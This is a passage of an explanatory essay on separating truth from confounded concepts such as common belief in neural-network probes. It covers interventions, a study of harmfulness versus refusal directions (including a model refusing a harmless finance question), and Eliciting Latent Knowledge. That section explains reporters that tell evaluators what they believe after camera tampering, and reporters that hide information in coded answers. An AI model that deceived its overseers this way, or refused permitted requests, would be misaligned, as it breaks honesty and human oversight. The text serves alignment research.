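The sum runs over the four combinations of the two heads' predictions y₁ and y₂. Suppose the unlabelled statements contain all four combinations of truth and common belief equally often. Two heads that both track truth have a mutual information of 1 bit. A head that tracks truth and one that always predicts the opposite also have 1 bit, because each prediction determines the other. One head for truth and one for belief have 0 bits. This is why Lee and colleagues minimise mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement, which would be highest for the pair of opposites.

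This works as intended in the two-coordinate network. Every linear probe that fits the confounded labels follows either truth or belief on disagreement cases, except the one that scores all of those cases at the cut-off. So if two heads have zero mutual information, one must follow truth and the other must follow belief.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on pictures of birds, after removing every training picture of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest accuracy. An ordinary pair of independently trained networks reached 34.8%. Using extra labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both networks had learned the background. The new method reached 82.4%.

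Training does not determine which head is the right one. Lee and colleagues choose by requesting labels for the unlabelled inputs on which the heads disagree most. They used 16 labels by default, but one was enough in a task that joined a picture of a handwritten digit to one of a vehicle. In that task's training data, zeros always appeared next to cars and ones next to trucks. The researchers could also choose a head for this task without any new labels, by checking which part of the picture each head responded to. Both methods rely on information from a person, since the second requires knowing that the vehicle is what matters.

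These experiments used image and text classifiers trained as whole networks, but the same loss could train several linear probes on fixed activations. The unlabelled data would have to include many statements on which truth and belief differ. If they differ on only 10% of the statements, a truth head and a belief head still share about 0.53 bits of information. The loss would then favour replacing one of them, possibly the truth head, with a head less related to the other. Using only two heads is also risky when three or more concepts coincide in the training data.

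Checking which part of the input a head responds to would not help much with truth and belief, since both depend on the same words. Choosing between the heads would require labels, and a pharmacologist should label statements about antibiotics. The method would reduce the number of questions for the pharmacologist, because the statements on which the probes disagree most are the ones worth asking about.

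## What interventions inside the network can and cannot add

A researcher with access to a network can change its activations directly and see how the output responds. If the network uses truth and common belief for different purposes, this might separate the two concepts even when no available input does. It can work only if someone can recognise which change in the output belongs to which concept.

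### Steering, erasing and swapping

Let u be a direction of length 1, h the activation for one input and h′ the activation for another input, the donor. There are three common ways to change h:

steering: h + αu

erasing: h − (u · h)u

swapping: h − (u · h)u + (u · h′)u

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction to the activation, which tests whether this is enough to change the output. Erasing removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, which tests whether the output depends on that part. Swapping replaces that part with the donor's. If that part carries the answer to a question, the network should then give the answer that fits the donor. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes swapping the whole activations of a chosen set of components and measuring how often the swap succeeds.

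Interventions inside a network can show whether it uses the information that a probe reads. Rane and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers erased a property from a language model's representations, and the model's predictions often stayed the same.

### A blended direction stays blended

The two-coordinate network, h = (a·t, c·b), shows what happens when the direction comes from confounded data. With a = 1 and c = 3, a true statement that people believe has the activation (1, 3), and the difference-in-means probe points in the same direction. Two versions of this network could differ only in how they use the activation, with one computing its output from truth, as 3 times the first coordinate, and the other from belief, as the second coordinate.

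| Intervention | New activation | Output computed from truth | Output computed from belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Steering halfway to zero along the probe's direction | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Erasing the probe's direction | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Swapping in the part from a false, disbelieved statement | (−1, −3) | −3 | −3 |
| Erasing the truth axis alone | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

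The first three interventions have the same effect on both versions, because they change truth and belief together. Only the last one distinguishes between the versions, and it requires a direction that could not be identified from the confounded data.

Erasing the probe's direction removes both concepts from every training activation, but not from activations where the two concepts differ. For a true statement that people reject, the erasure changes the activation from (1, −3) to (1.8, −0.6), so the truth coordinate grows. A researcher who checks the erasure only on statements like those in training would wrongly conclude that the network had lost all information about truth.

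Interventions can still help if the network's output expresses the two concepts separately. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether "Paris is in France" is true and, in a separate prompt, whether most people believe it. Both answers should be "yes". If steering along some direction changes only the answer about truth, the researcher has produced an internal state that separates the concepts, using the wording of the two questions instead of a sentence whose truth and belief labels differ.

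This wouldn't be conclusive, however. A model with no separate representation of truth might answer both questions from common belief. A direction that changes only one answer might act on the word "yes" in that prompt rather than on any judgment about Paris. And if the probe's direction changes both answers, as a blend of truth and common belief should, the researcher still has to find a better direction.

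### Harding's three conditions

Levinstein and Herrmann use a story about stock prices to explain the difference between the information a network contains and the information it uses. A forecaster has an uncle who is always wrong about stocks, and makes accurate forecasts by predicting the opposite of what the uncle predicts. The forecasts come entirely from the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since he buys stocks according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe is trained for its own accuracy, so it can turn the information in a network into accurate labels that the network doesn't use.

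Levinstein and Herrmann use the story to motivate Harding's three conditions for representation: information, use and possible misrepresentation. The forecasts satisfy the information condition but not the use condition.

A pattern found by a confounded probe can meet all three conditions for both concepts:

- **Information:** On the training distribution, truth and common belief have the same values, so the pattern carries exactly as much information about one as about the other.
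- **Use:** If erasing the pattern changes the output, the network uses the pattern. The experiment is the same whichever name the researcher gives it.
- **Misrepresentation:** If the pattern marks "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" as true, it is wrong about truth and also about what people believe.

The last condition requires only that errors be possible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses an internal variable that, during normal operation, always matches whether two faces show the same expression. The paper argues that such a variable can still misrepresent the faces in a network that outputs the wrong label. So a pattern can meet the condition even if it agrees perfectly with a property during normal operation.

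Philosophers disagree about whether to keep this condition. Harding defends it by arguing that representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. For confounded concepts, though, errors are especially informative. A pattern that marks "Antibiotics kill viruses" as true is mistaken if it represents truth and correct if it represents common belief. One could decide between these descriptions by checking whether the pattern makes the network fail at its task on that sentence, but this again requires a case where truth and common belief differ.

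### Harmfulness and refusal

The most convincing example of a network representing two confounded concepts separately involves harmfulness and refusal in chatbots. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a probe trained on typical examples could detect either harmfulness or the coming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two in Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B.

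They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it and lead into the model's reply. Removing these formatting tokens reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and by smaller amounts in the other models. This suggested that much of the decision to refuse forms after the request ends.

At each position, Zhao and colleagues computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. Harmfulness and refusal always coincide in these examples, so the researchers then tested requests where they differ, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question that Llama 3 refused. At the end of the request, refused harmless requests were on average closer to the accepted harmless ones, and accepted harmful requests were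 closer to the refused harmful ones. After the formatting tokens, the pattern reversed, although in Llama 2 only in the later layers. Averages computed from the same labels therefore captured harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal after the formatting tokens.

The evidence so far came from disagreement cases, without any intervention. Ordinary steering added little to it. Zhao and colleagues took the difference in means at each position as a direction and added it to harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94% and the refusal direction to 100%. Both directions caused refusals, even though their cosine similarity was low (around 0.1 in Llama 2).

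Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two concepts should have opposite effects. After a harmless request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Without steering, the answer should be "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. They report this pattern for Qwen2 and Llama 3.

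The evidence for the harmfulness direction is strong, because a direction that only encouraged refusal would not produce "Certainly", and one that only encouraged agreement would not make the model refuse ordinary requests. The evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm is weaker, because "No" is also a typical way to refuse. The direction could have made the request seem more harmful while pushing the answer more strongly towards "No". The interventions also acted on different parts of the input. Steering with the refusal direction had almost no effect when applied only to the request's tokens, so the researchers applied it to the whole input, including the added question.

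A detector based on the harmfulness direction shows how incomplete the separation was. It classified a request as harmful if the request's activations were closer, on average across the layers, to those of harmful examples than to those of harmless ones. The table gives the detector's accuracy on disagreement cases.

| Model | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
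| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the detector recognised only just over half of the harmful requests that the model accepted. A better cut-off might help, but these figures already somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers had improved it by adding harmful examples from outside the original set, including some that the models accepted. Some of the harmless training examples also came from the same collection as the harmless test questions.

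"Harmfulness" may also cover several concepts. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each kind of harm. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the others, compared with 0.89 for the matching refusal directions. When they tried to make Qwen2 treat requests from this category as harmless, using the category's own direction worked every time, but using the direction for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time. They describe their paper as an existence proof, and they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

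The experiment is persuasive because anyone can see whether a model refuses, and people can label many requests as harmful or harmless. Truth and common belief are harder to tell apart from a model's behaviour. A model that answers "yes" to the antibiotics claim might represent it as true, or might be repeating what people say.

### Neckties, beards and shared variance

Sometimes an intervention reveals a confound through a side effect. Rane and colleagues describe an earlier study of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. Directions trained to detect the two pointed nearly the same way. When the researchers steered an image generator along the "necktie" direction, it also added facial hair, such as a moustache. Because the facial hair is visible in the image, we can tell that the direction represents more than neckties.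 The result is harder to interpret if steering along a "truth" direction makes a language model label a sentence true, because the intervention could have changed how the model represents either the sentence's truth or its popularity.

Rane and colleagues also mention methods that make two correlated directions perpendicular after training. These methods need two distinct directions. Some photographs are labeled as showing a beard or a necktie but not both, so the directions for those concepts differ slightly. Perfectly confounded concepts give a single direction, so these methods cannot separate them.

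Their own method, ICON decomposition (August 2026), considers all the available concepts together and divides the variance of a layer's activations among them, leaving a share that none of them explains. It works well for concepts that are correlated but not identical. In the skin-cancer experiment described earlier, a linear probe was misled by an artifact that the classifier had never seen in training. ICON assigned that artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers at every correlation tested.

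When two concepts could explain the same variance, the data do not determine how to divide it. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and, by convention, assign the shared part to the concept with the larger weight in the decomposition. If two concepts have the same value on every input, their weights are equal, and whichever concept the calculation takes first receives all the shared variance. The result could therefore depend on the order of the columns in the dataset.

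The ICON paper recommends checking the method's results with other tests, and the researchers' own checks depended on having examples in which the concepts did not coincide. ICON attributed the output of a classifier that detected binge drinking from brain scans mainly to the person's sex. To test this, the researchers trained a new classifier on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to chance. They could not build a similar test of employment status for a network that predicted age, partly because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

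### Features from broader data

A confound in the probe's dataset may be absent from the much larger body of text used to train a sparse autoencoder. Ordinary text includes myths, corrections and surprising discoveries, so an autoencoder trained on it might find one feature for truth and another for common belief. It would need no labels, but it would rely on cases in the broader text where the two differ.

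Even if truth and belief vary independently, an autoencoder might not find the concepts the researcher wants. The two-coordinate network then produces four activations, (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Describing each activation with separate features for truth and belief takes two active features, with a combined strength of 1 + 3 = 4. Giving each combination its own feature takes only one active feature, with a strength of √10 ≈ 3.2. An autoencoder that penalises total strength and has enough features would therefore tend to learn features such as "true but not commonly believed". Inductive bias would again decide the result, although the autoencoder would at least separate the four combinations.

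A researcher also has to decide what each feature means by looking at other texts that activate it, and would have to recognise some of those texts as true but disbelieved or false but popular. A feature can respond to something narrower than the concept it is named after. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which a sparse autoencoder appeared to separate harmfulness from refusal, but the harmfulness features often responded to dangerous words in the prompt. Steering a feature that predicts only one concept can still affect others, as Mueller and colleagues found with their grammar.

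### Tracing what a score depends on

Researchers can also trace how the network produces the activation that a probe reads. This could expose a confound if, for example, the score for a statement depended on features for popular opinion. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They replaced part of each layer with an approximation built from sparse features, then traced which features contributed to a probe's score for a given prompt. They also traced the features that contributed to the model's next token.

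Removing features shows whether the probe and the output depend on the same features. The table gives the results for the toxicity and truth probes on Gemma-2-2B. The two probes' scores are on different scales.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those traced only from the probe's score | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
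| Those traced only from the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those traced from both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, many of the features that contributed to the probe's score had no effect on the next token. The truth score depended mostly on features that also affected the output, which is some evidence for Harding's use condition. But this doesn't show that the network uses those features as information about truth. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that were traced only from the truth probe's score barely changed that score, so the separation Palit and colleagues report does not hold for every model and concept.

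Tracing can rule out some alternative concepts, such as one that depends only on whether a sentence contains "not". It is less useful when truth and belief share most of their computation. A network would probably retrieve the same association between Paris and France whether it was judging if "Paris is in France" is true or if it is widely believed. The two computations might differ only for sentences like the one about antibiotics, and researchers would again need to know which feature represents the facts and which represents the misconception.

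### More than one explanation of the same network

A trace may also be only one of several explanations that fit the network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. An explanation that keeps only A and sets B to 0 reproduces every output, and so does one that keeps only B and sets A to 0. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't settle which to choose, because both have one component.

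Changing one component at a time shows that the network uses both A and B. If X is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, while the explanation containing only A predicts 0. Changing B rules out the explanation containing only B in the same way. If A represented truth and B common belief, the researcher would learn more than the labels could show, but the experiment would not show which component represented which.

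Similar ambiguity occurs in trained networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested every set of hidden units in 30 small recurrent networks that had all learned to track perfectly whether a count was odd or even. Carrying the answer reliably took two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Researchers studying language models look for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well.

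How much this matters depends on whether the rival circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If this held generally, any of them could show what a probe depends on. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that reasonable changes to the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. The problem may be smaller when the model is confident of its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of reported groups of neurons and found alternatives less often in such cases. It also reports a case in which setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

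The choice of examples affects a circuit too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially. It also cites evidence that an explanation can fit the examples used to find it but fail on others. A circuit traced on statements about cities and Spanish words may therefore accurately describe how the network processes those statements but reveal little about how it processes a popular myth about antibiotics.

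## When nobody can label the cases on which the concepts differ

Every method so far for separating truth from common belief has needed someone to correctly label at least one statement on which the two differ. A pharmacologist can do this for statements about antibiotics, but nobody can do it for a mistake that everyone still makes, because every labeller shares the mistake and will confidently give the wrong label.

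Devbunova's crossed dataset of evaluation context and benchmark format did not have this problem. A user's message kept the label "deployment" after a language model rewrote it as a benchmark question, because Devbunova knew which collection the message came from. The format therefore could not influence the label. People who label statements as true or false usually have no such independent record, so they write down what they believe, even if they looked it up first.

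### Labels record a belief

Apart from slips, each label is the labeller's own judgment of the statement, whether or not that judgment is correct. If the labeller misjudges 50 of 10,000 statements, a probe that matches the truth perfectly appears to make 50 mistakes, while a probe that matches the labeller's judgment appears to make none.

One precaution is to keep only the statements that the labeller is sure of. Levinstein and Herrmann consider this necessary, but point out that it leaves rivals such as "true and commonly believed" in place. The labeller's judgment also remains a rival, because the labels never fit truth better than they fit that judgment. If the precaution works perfectly, e is zero, truth and the labeller's judgment are perfectly confounded, and the labels fit both equally well. If some confident mistakes remain, the labels fit the labeller's judgment better.

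Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to training a classifier on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand, and think that isolating truth is harder. Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on the background can look for a photo of a cow on sand, but a labeller can't pick out the statements he is wrong about, because once he recognised a mistake he would no longer be making it.

### The vault and the diamond

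*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works out what this means for a network that has more information than the people training it. In the paper's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor receives the first part of a camera's video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. People then judge whether the predicted outcome looks good. But some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, so the video would still show a diamond after a theft. The predictor can predict such a video only if its internal state somehow reflects the tampering.

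A second component, the reporter, reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". It does the same job as a probe, though it may be much more complex than a linear probe. People train it on situations they can judge confidently, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit all of these answers. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and converts this into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The table gives both reporters' answers to the question about the diamond.

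| Situation | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two situations correctly. If the tampering is good enough to fool them, they will label the third "yes", which favours the human simulator. In the notation above, the direct translator tracks truth and the human simulator tracks m.

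A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, so it can behave like the human simulator only if the network has already computed what people would believe. This is quite plausible for a language model trained to predict human writing. The quirky models, for example, seemed to represent Bob's answers even when the prompt named Alice.

Christiano and colleagues worry less about wrong labels than about the case where both reporters fit the labels perfectly. To make wrong labels less harmful, they suggest penalising only answers that a person finds clearly worse than some alternative, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. They also note that methods needing fewer examples can tolerate a higher error rate. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be acceptable. Such measures could at best keep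 the labels from favouring either reporter, and the inductive bias of training would then determine which one is learned.

### Better labellers and better simulators

Another approach is to find someone who can label the third situation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching the video, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets wrong a training example that the direct translator gets right.

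But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, also gets it right. This reporter fails only when an attack relies on something that people don't understand, such as an unknown property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. The operator could not have added such an attack to the training data.

AI assistants might help people discover this property of transistors, and the operator could then use it too. The remaining rival would be a reporter that simulates people who know about the property. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could still use regularities these people don't know, because gradient descent may find some regularities with much less computation than any process that has to explain them to people.

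The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a more systematic version of the idea. It reviews entries to a competition on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that the organisation held in early 2022, after publishing the vault example. Let H(1), H(2), …, H(N) be the judgments of increasingly careful labellers. One could train a reporter on all of them and hope that it extrapolates to the truth, but the reporter could instead learn H(M), the judgment of a labeller who is better than any in the training data but still fallible.

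Attaching the number n to each label might force the reporter to learn how the judgments change with n. But the simplest way to learn this may be to model how the labels were produced, and the Alignment Research Center expects such a reporter to behave badly for values of n that could never occur in training.

For statements about medicine, we might improve the labels by replacing the public's judgments with a pharmacologist's, and then with those of a panel given a year to run experiments. Each step rules out a concept that the probe could plausibly have been tracking instead of truth. A probe that tracked the panel's beliefs would be wrong about far fewer statements than one that tracked public opinion, which would be good enough for many purposes, but it would still repeat the panel's mistakes.

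### Rewarding something other than matching labels

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, training might favour the direct translator in some other way, such as through a reward or penalty added to the loss. The Alignment Research Center's competition drew 197 proposals, many of which took this approach, and awarded 32 prizes. None of the proposals the center discusses is a complete solution, and it gives a counterexample to each of the main families.

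One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Suppose two situations produce the same video, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers, so it should earn more reward. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the video would put the chance of a theft at 10%, this reporter answers "stolen" for an arbitrary 10% of states. Its answers vary with the state but are unrelated to whether the diamond is there.

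Random answers are not much use, so other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A reporter could earn this reward by using a code, for instance by conveying information through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't check. Limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent blocks the simplest codes. But the reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts that can't be determined from the video, such as events on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this counterexample needs a further pessimistic assumption, because computing such a code may be too difficult in practice.

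A third proposal was to require the reporter to be continuous. A robber might put a screen in front of the camera, more quickly on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". One could therefore penalise a reporter when its answers change a lot between two very similar states of the predictor. But similar states need not represent similar situations. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning, so the penalty falls on the direct translator.

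These counterexamples show that a proposal can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they find one plausible failure. In the typical failure, the predictor works so differently from human thinking that simulating a person is simpler than translating the predictor's state. In current language models, a direction for truth may be no harder to read than a direction for human belief. Penalties on the reporter's complexity would then do little to favour either.

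Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation. The human simulator has to infer an answer from the video, whereas the direct translator can reuse computation that the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that, on some training set, this advantage would be enough to make training favour the direct translator. However, the penalty does not help with linear probes at a fixed layer, because every direction takes the same amount of computation to read.

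### What a formal treatment proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) turned the informal argument into theorems. The paper represents training as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, an AI judges whether code is correct. Y is whether the code is correct, E is the best guess of an evaluator, such as an engineer, and D is the AI's answer. The AI earns 1 point if D matches E and 0 otherwise. It is honest if it always reports the value of Y that is most probable according to its own model of the world. An "evaluation simulator", which generalises the human simulator to any source of feedback, instead reports what the evaluator would believe.

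One theorem concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes, which the AI can predict from what it observes. Suppose an engineer overlooks a certain kind of bug 90% of the time. When the code contains this bug, the honest answer earns 0.1 points on average, and calling the code correct earns 0.9. Any AI that maximises its points will therefore give the engineer's answer. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer has a 20% chance of misjudging any piece of code, the honest answer still earns 0.8 points and the wrong one 0.2.

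The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In training, an AI that aims to match the truth behaves identically to one that aims to match the evaluator (an evaluation simulator), so they score the same. If the training method selects only on performance, it may produce the evaluation simulator. The argument resembles the earlier proof that truth and common belief have the same loss on a perfectly confounded dataset.

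This second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that training may produce the simulator. Indifference is also a strong assumption. Real training methods are biased towards some solutions, and a researcher who fits a linear probe at a middle layer adds further biases. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference relative to what the developers know, so an inductive bias towards honesty gives developers no assurance unless they have some reason to believe it exists.

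Other assumptions make the problem easier, so relaxing them would not help. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables and understand questions in the same way. They also consider only questions about the value of a variable. Christiano and colleagues give an example outside these assumptions, where people attribute influenza to miasma, or bad air, while the AI represents viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party, it is not obvious how a truthful AI should answer whether miasma was present.

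The impossibility result covers training that depends only on the AI's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues leave the study of feedback based on a network's internal workings to future work, so they have not proved that probes must fail. However, the labels used to fit a probe, like the evaluator's feedback, come from someone who can be wrong.

### Testing probes on errors that someone has found

None of these arguments shows that actual probes follow their labellers. Researchers can investigate this using cases where the labeller is wrong and the researcher knows the right answer.

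Errors that people have since corrected can provide such cases. A researcher could train a probe on statements that an educated person in 1880 would have labelled correctly, then test it on that person's mistakes, such as belief in the luminiferous aether. Suppose the probe's outputs matched modern science on all of 30 independent mistakes. A probe that matched the old belief even 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of achieving this (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04).

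This result would be good evidence that the probe does not track what people believed in 1880. But current language models learn from text that includes the corrections, so the probe could be tracking what experts believe now. A network trained only on text from before 1880 would avoid this problem, though it might never have learned the right answers. The test would also include only mistakes that people have found, and mistakes that nobody has found may have left fewer traces in the text for a network to learn from.

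Experimenters can create similar cases by withholding information from labellers. The example of the vault and its operator is a thought experiment of this kind. In a real experiment, engineers could label programs after a quick reading, while the experimenter withheld the results of thorough tests. The probe would learn only from the engineers' labels, and the experimenter would score it on programs that the engineers had misjudged. By varying the number of misjudged programs in the training data, the experimenter could also measure how many wrong labels a probe can tolerate.

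If the probe classified most of the misjudged programs correctly, there would be some reason to hope that a probe trained on the best available human labels could also be right where those labels are wrong. Because the test results would be used only for scoring, training would not have directly rewarded the probe for simulating someone who had seen them. Its success would not be direct evidence about errors that nobody has found, because the experimenter's answer would also be wrong whenever the tests missed a bug.

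The programmer of a simulated world can look up every fact in it, and so can know the withheld answers for certain. For this reason, some entrants in the competition proposed training reporters in simulations. The Alignment Research Center replied that it would be very hard to build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, and that a reporter that translates directly in a simulation might not do so in the real world.

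The quirky models also provide evidence that probes trained on easy questions work on hard ones. This is encouraging for questions that labellers would leave blank as too difficult. But Mallen and colleagues could score the probes only because they knew the answers to the hard questions.

Undiscovered errors may also differ from hard questions in that they often look easy. Many of the Americans who believed in 1988 that antibiotics kill viruses were probably sure of it. Labellers who shared this belief would have marked the statement true instead of leaving it blank, so the probe's training data would have included the mistake. Tests of easy-to-hard transfer with correct labels don't cover this situation, but an experiment with poorly informed labellers could.

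Some questions that nobody can answer today will have answers later. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle observed the planet about one degree from the calculated position. Researchers could similarly record a probe's scores for claims that scientists have not yet tested, then compare the scores with the eventual results.

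The most informative claims would be those on which the probe contradicted a confident expert consensus, because a probe that tracked expert belief would agree with the experts. Most of these disagreements would probably be ordinary mistakes by the probe. But if later experiments supported the probe's answers much more often than they supported similar claims chosen without it, this would be evidence that the probe had picked up information the experts lacked.
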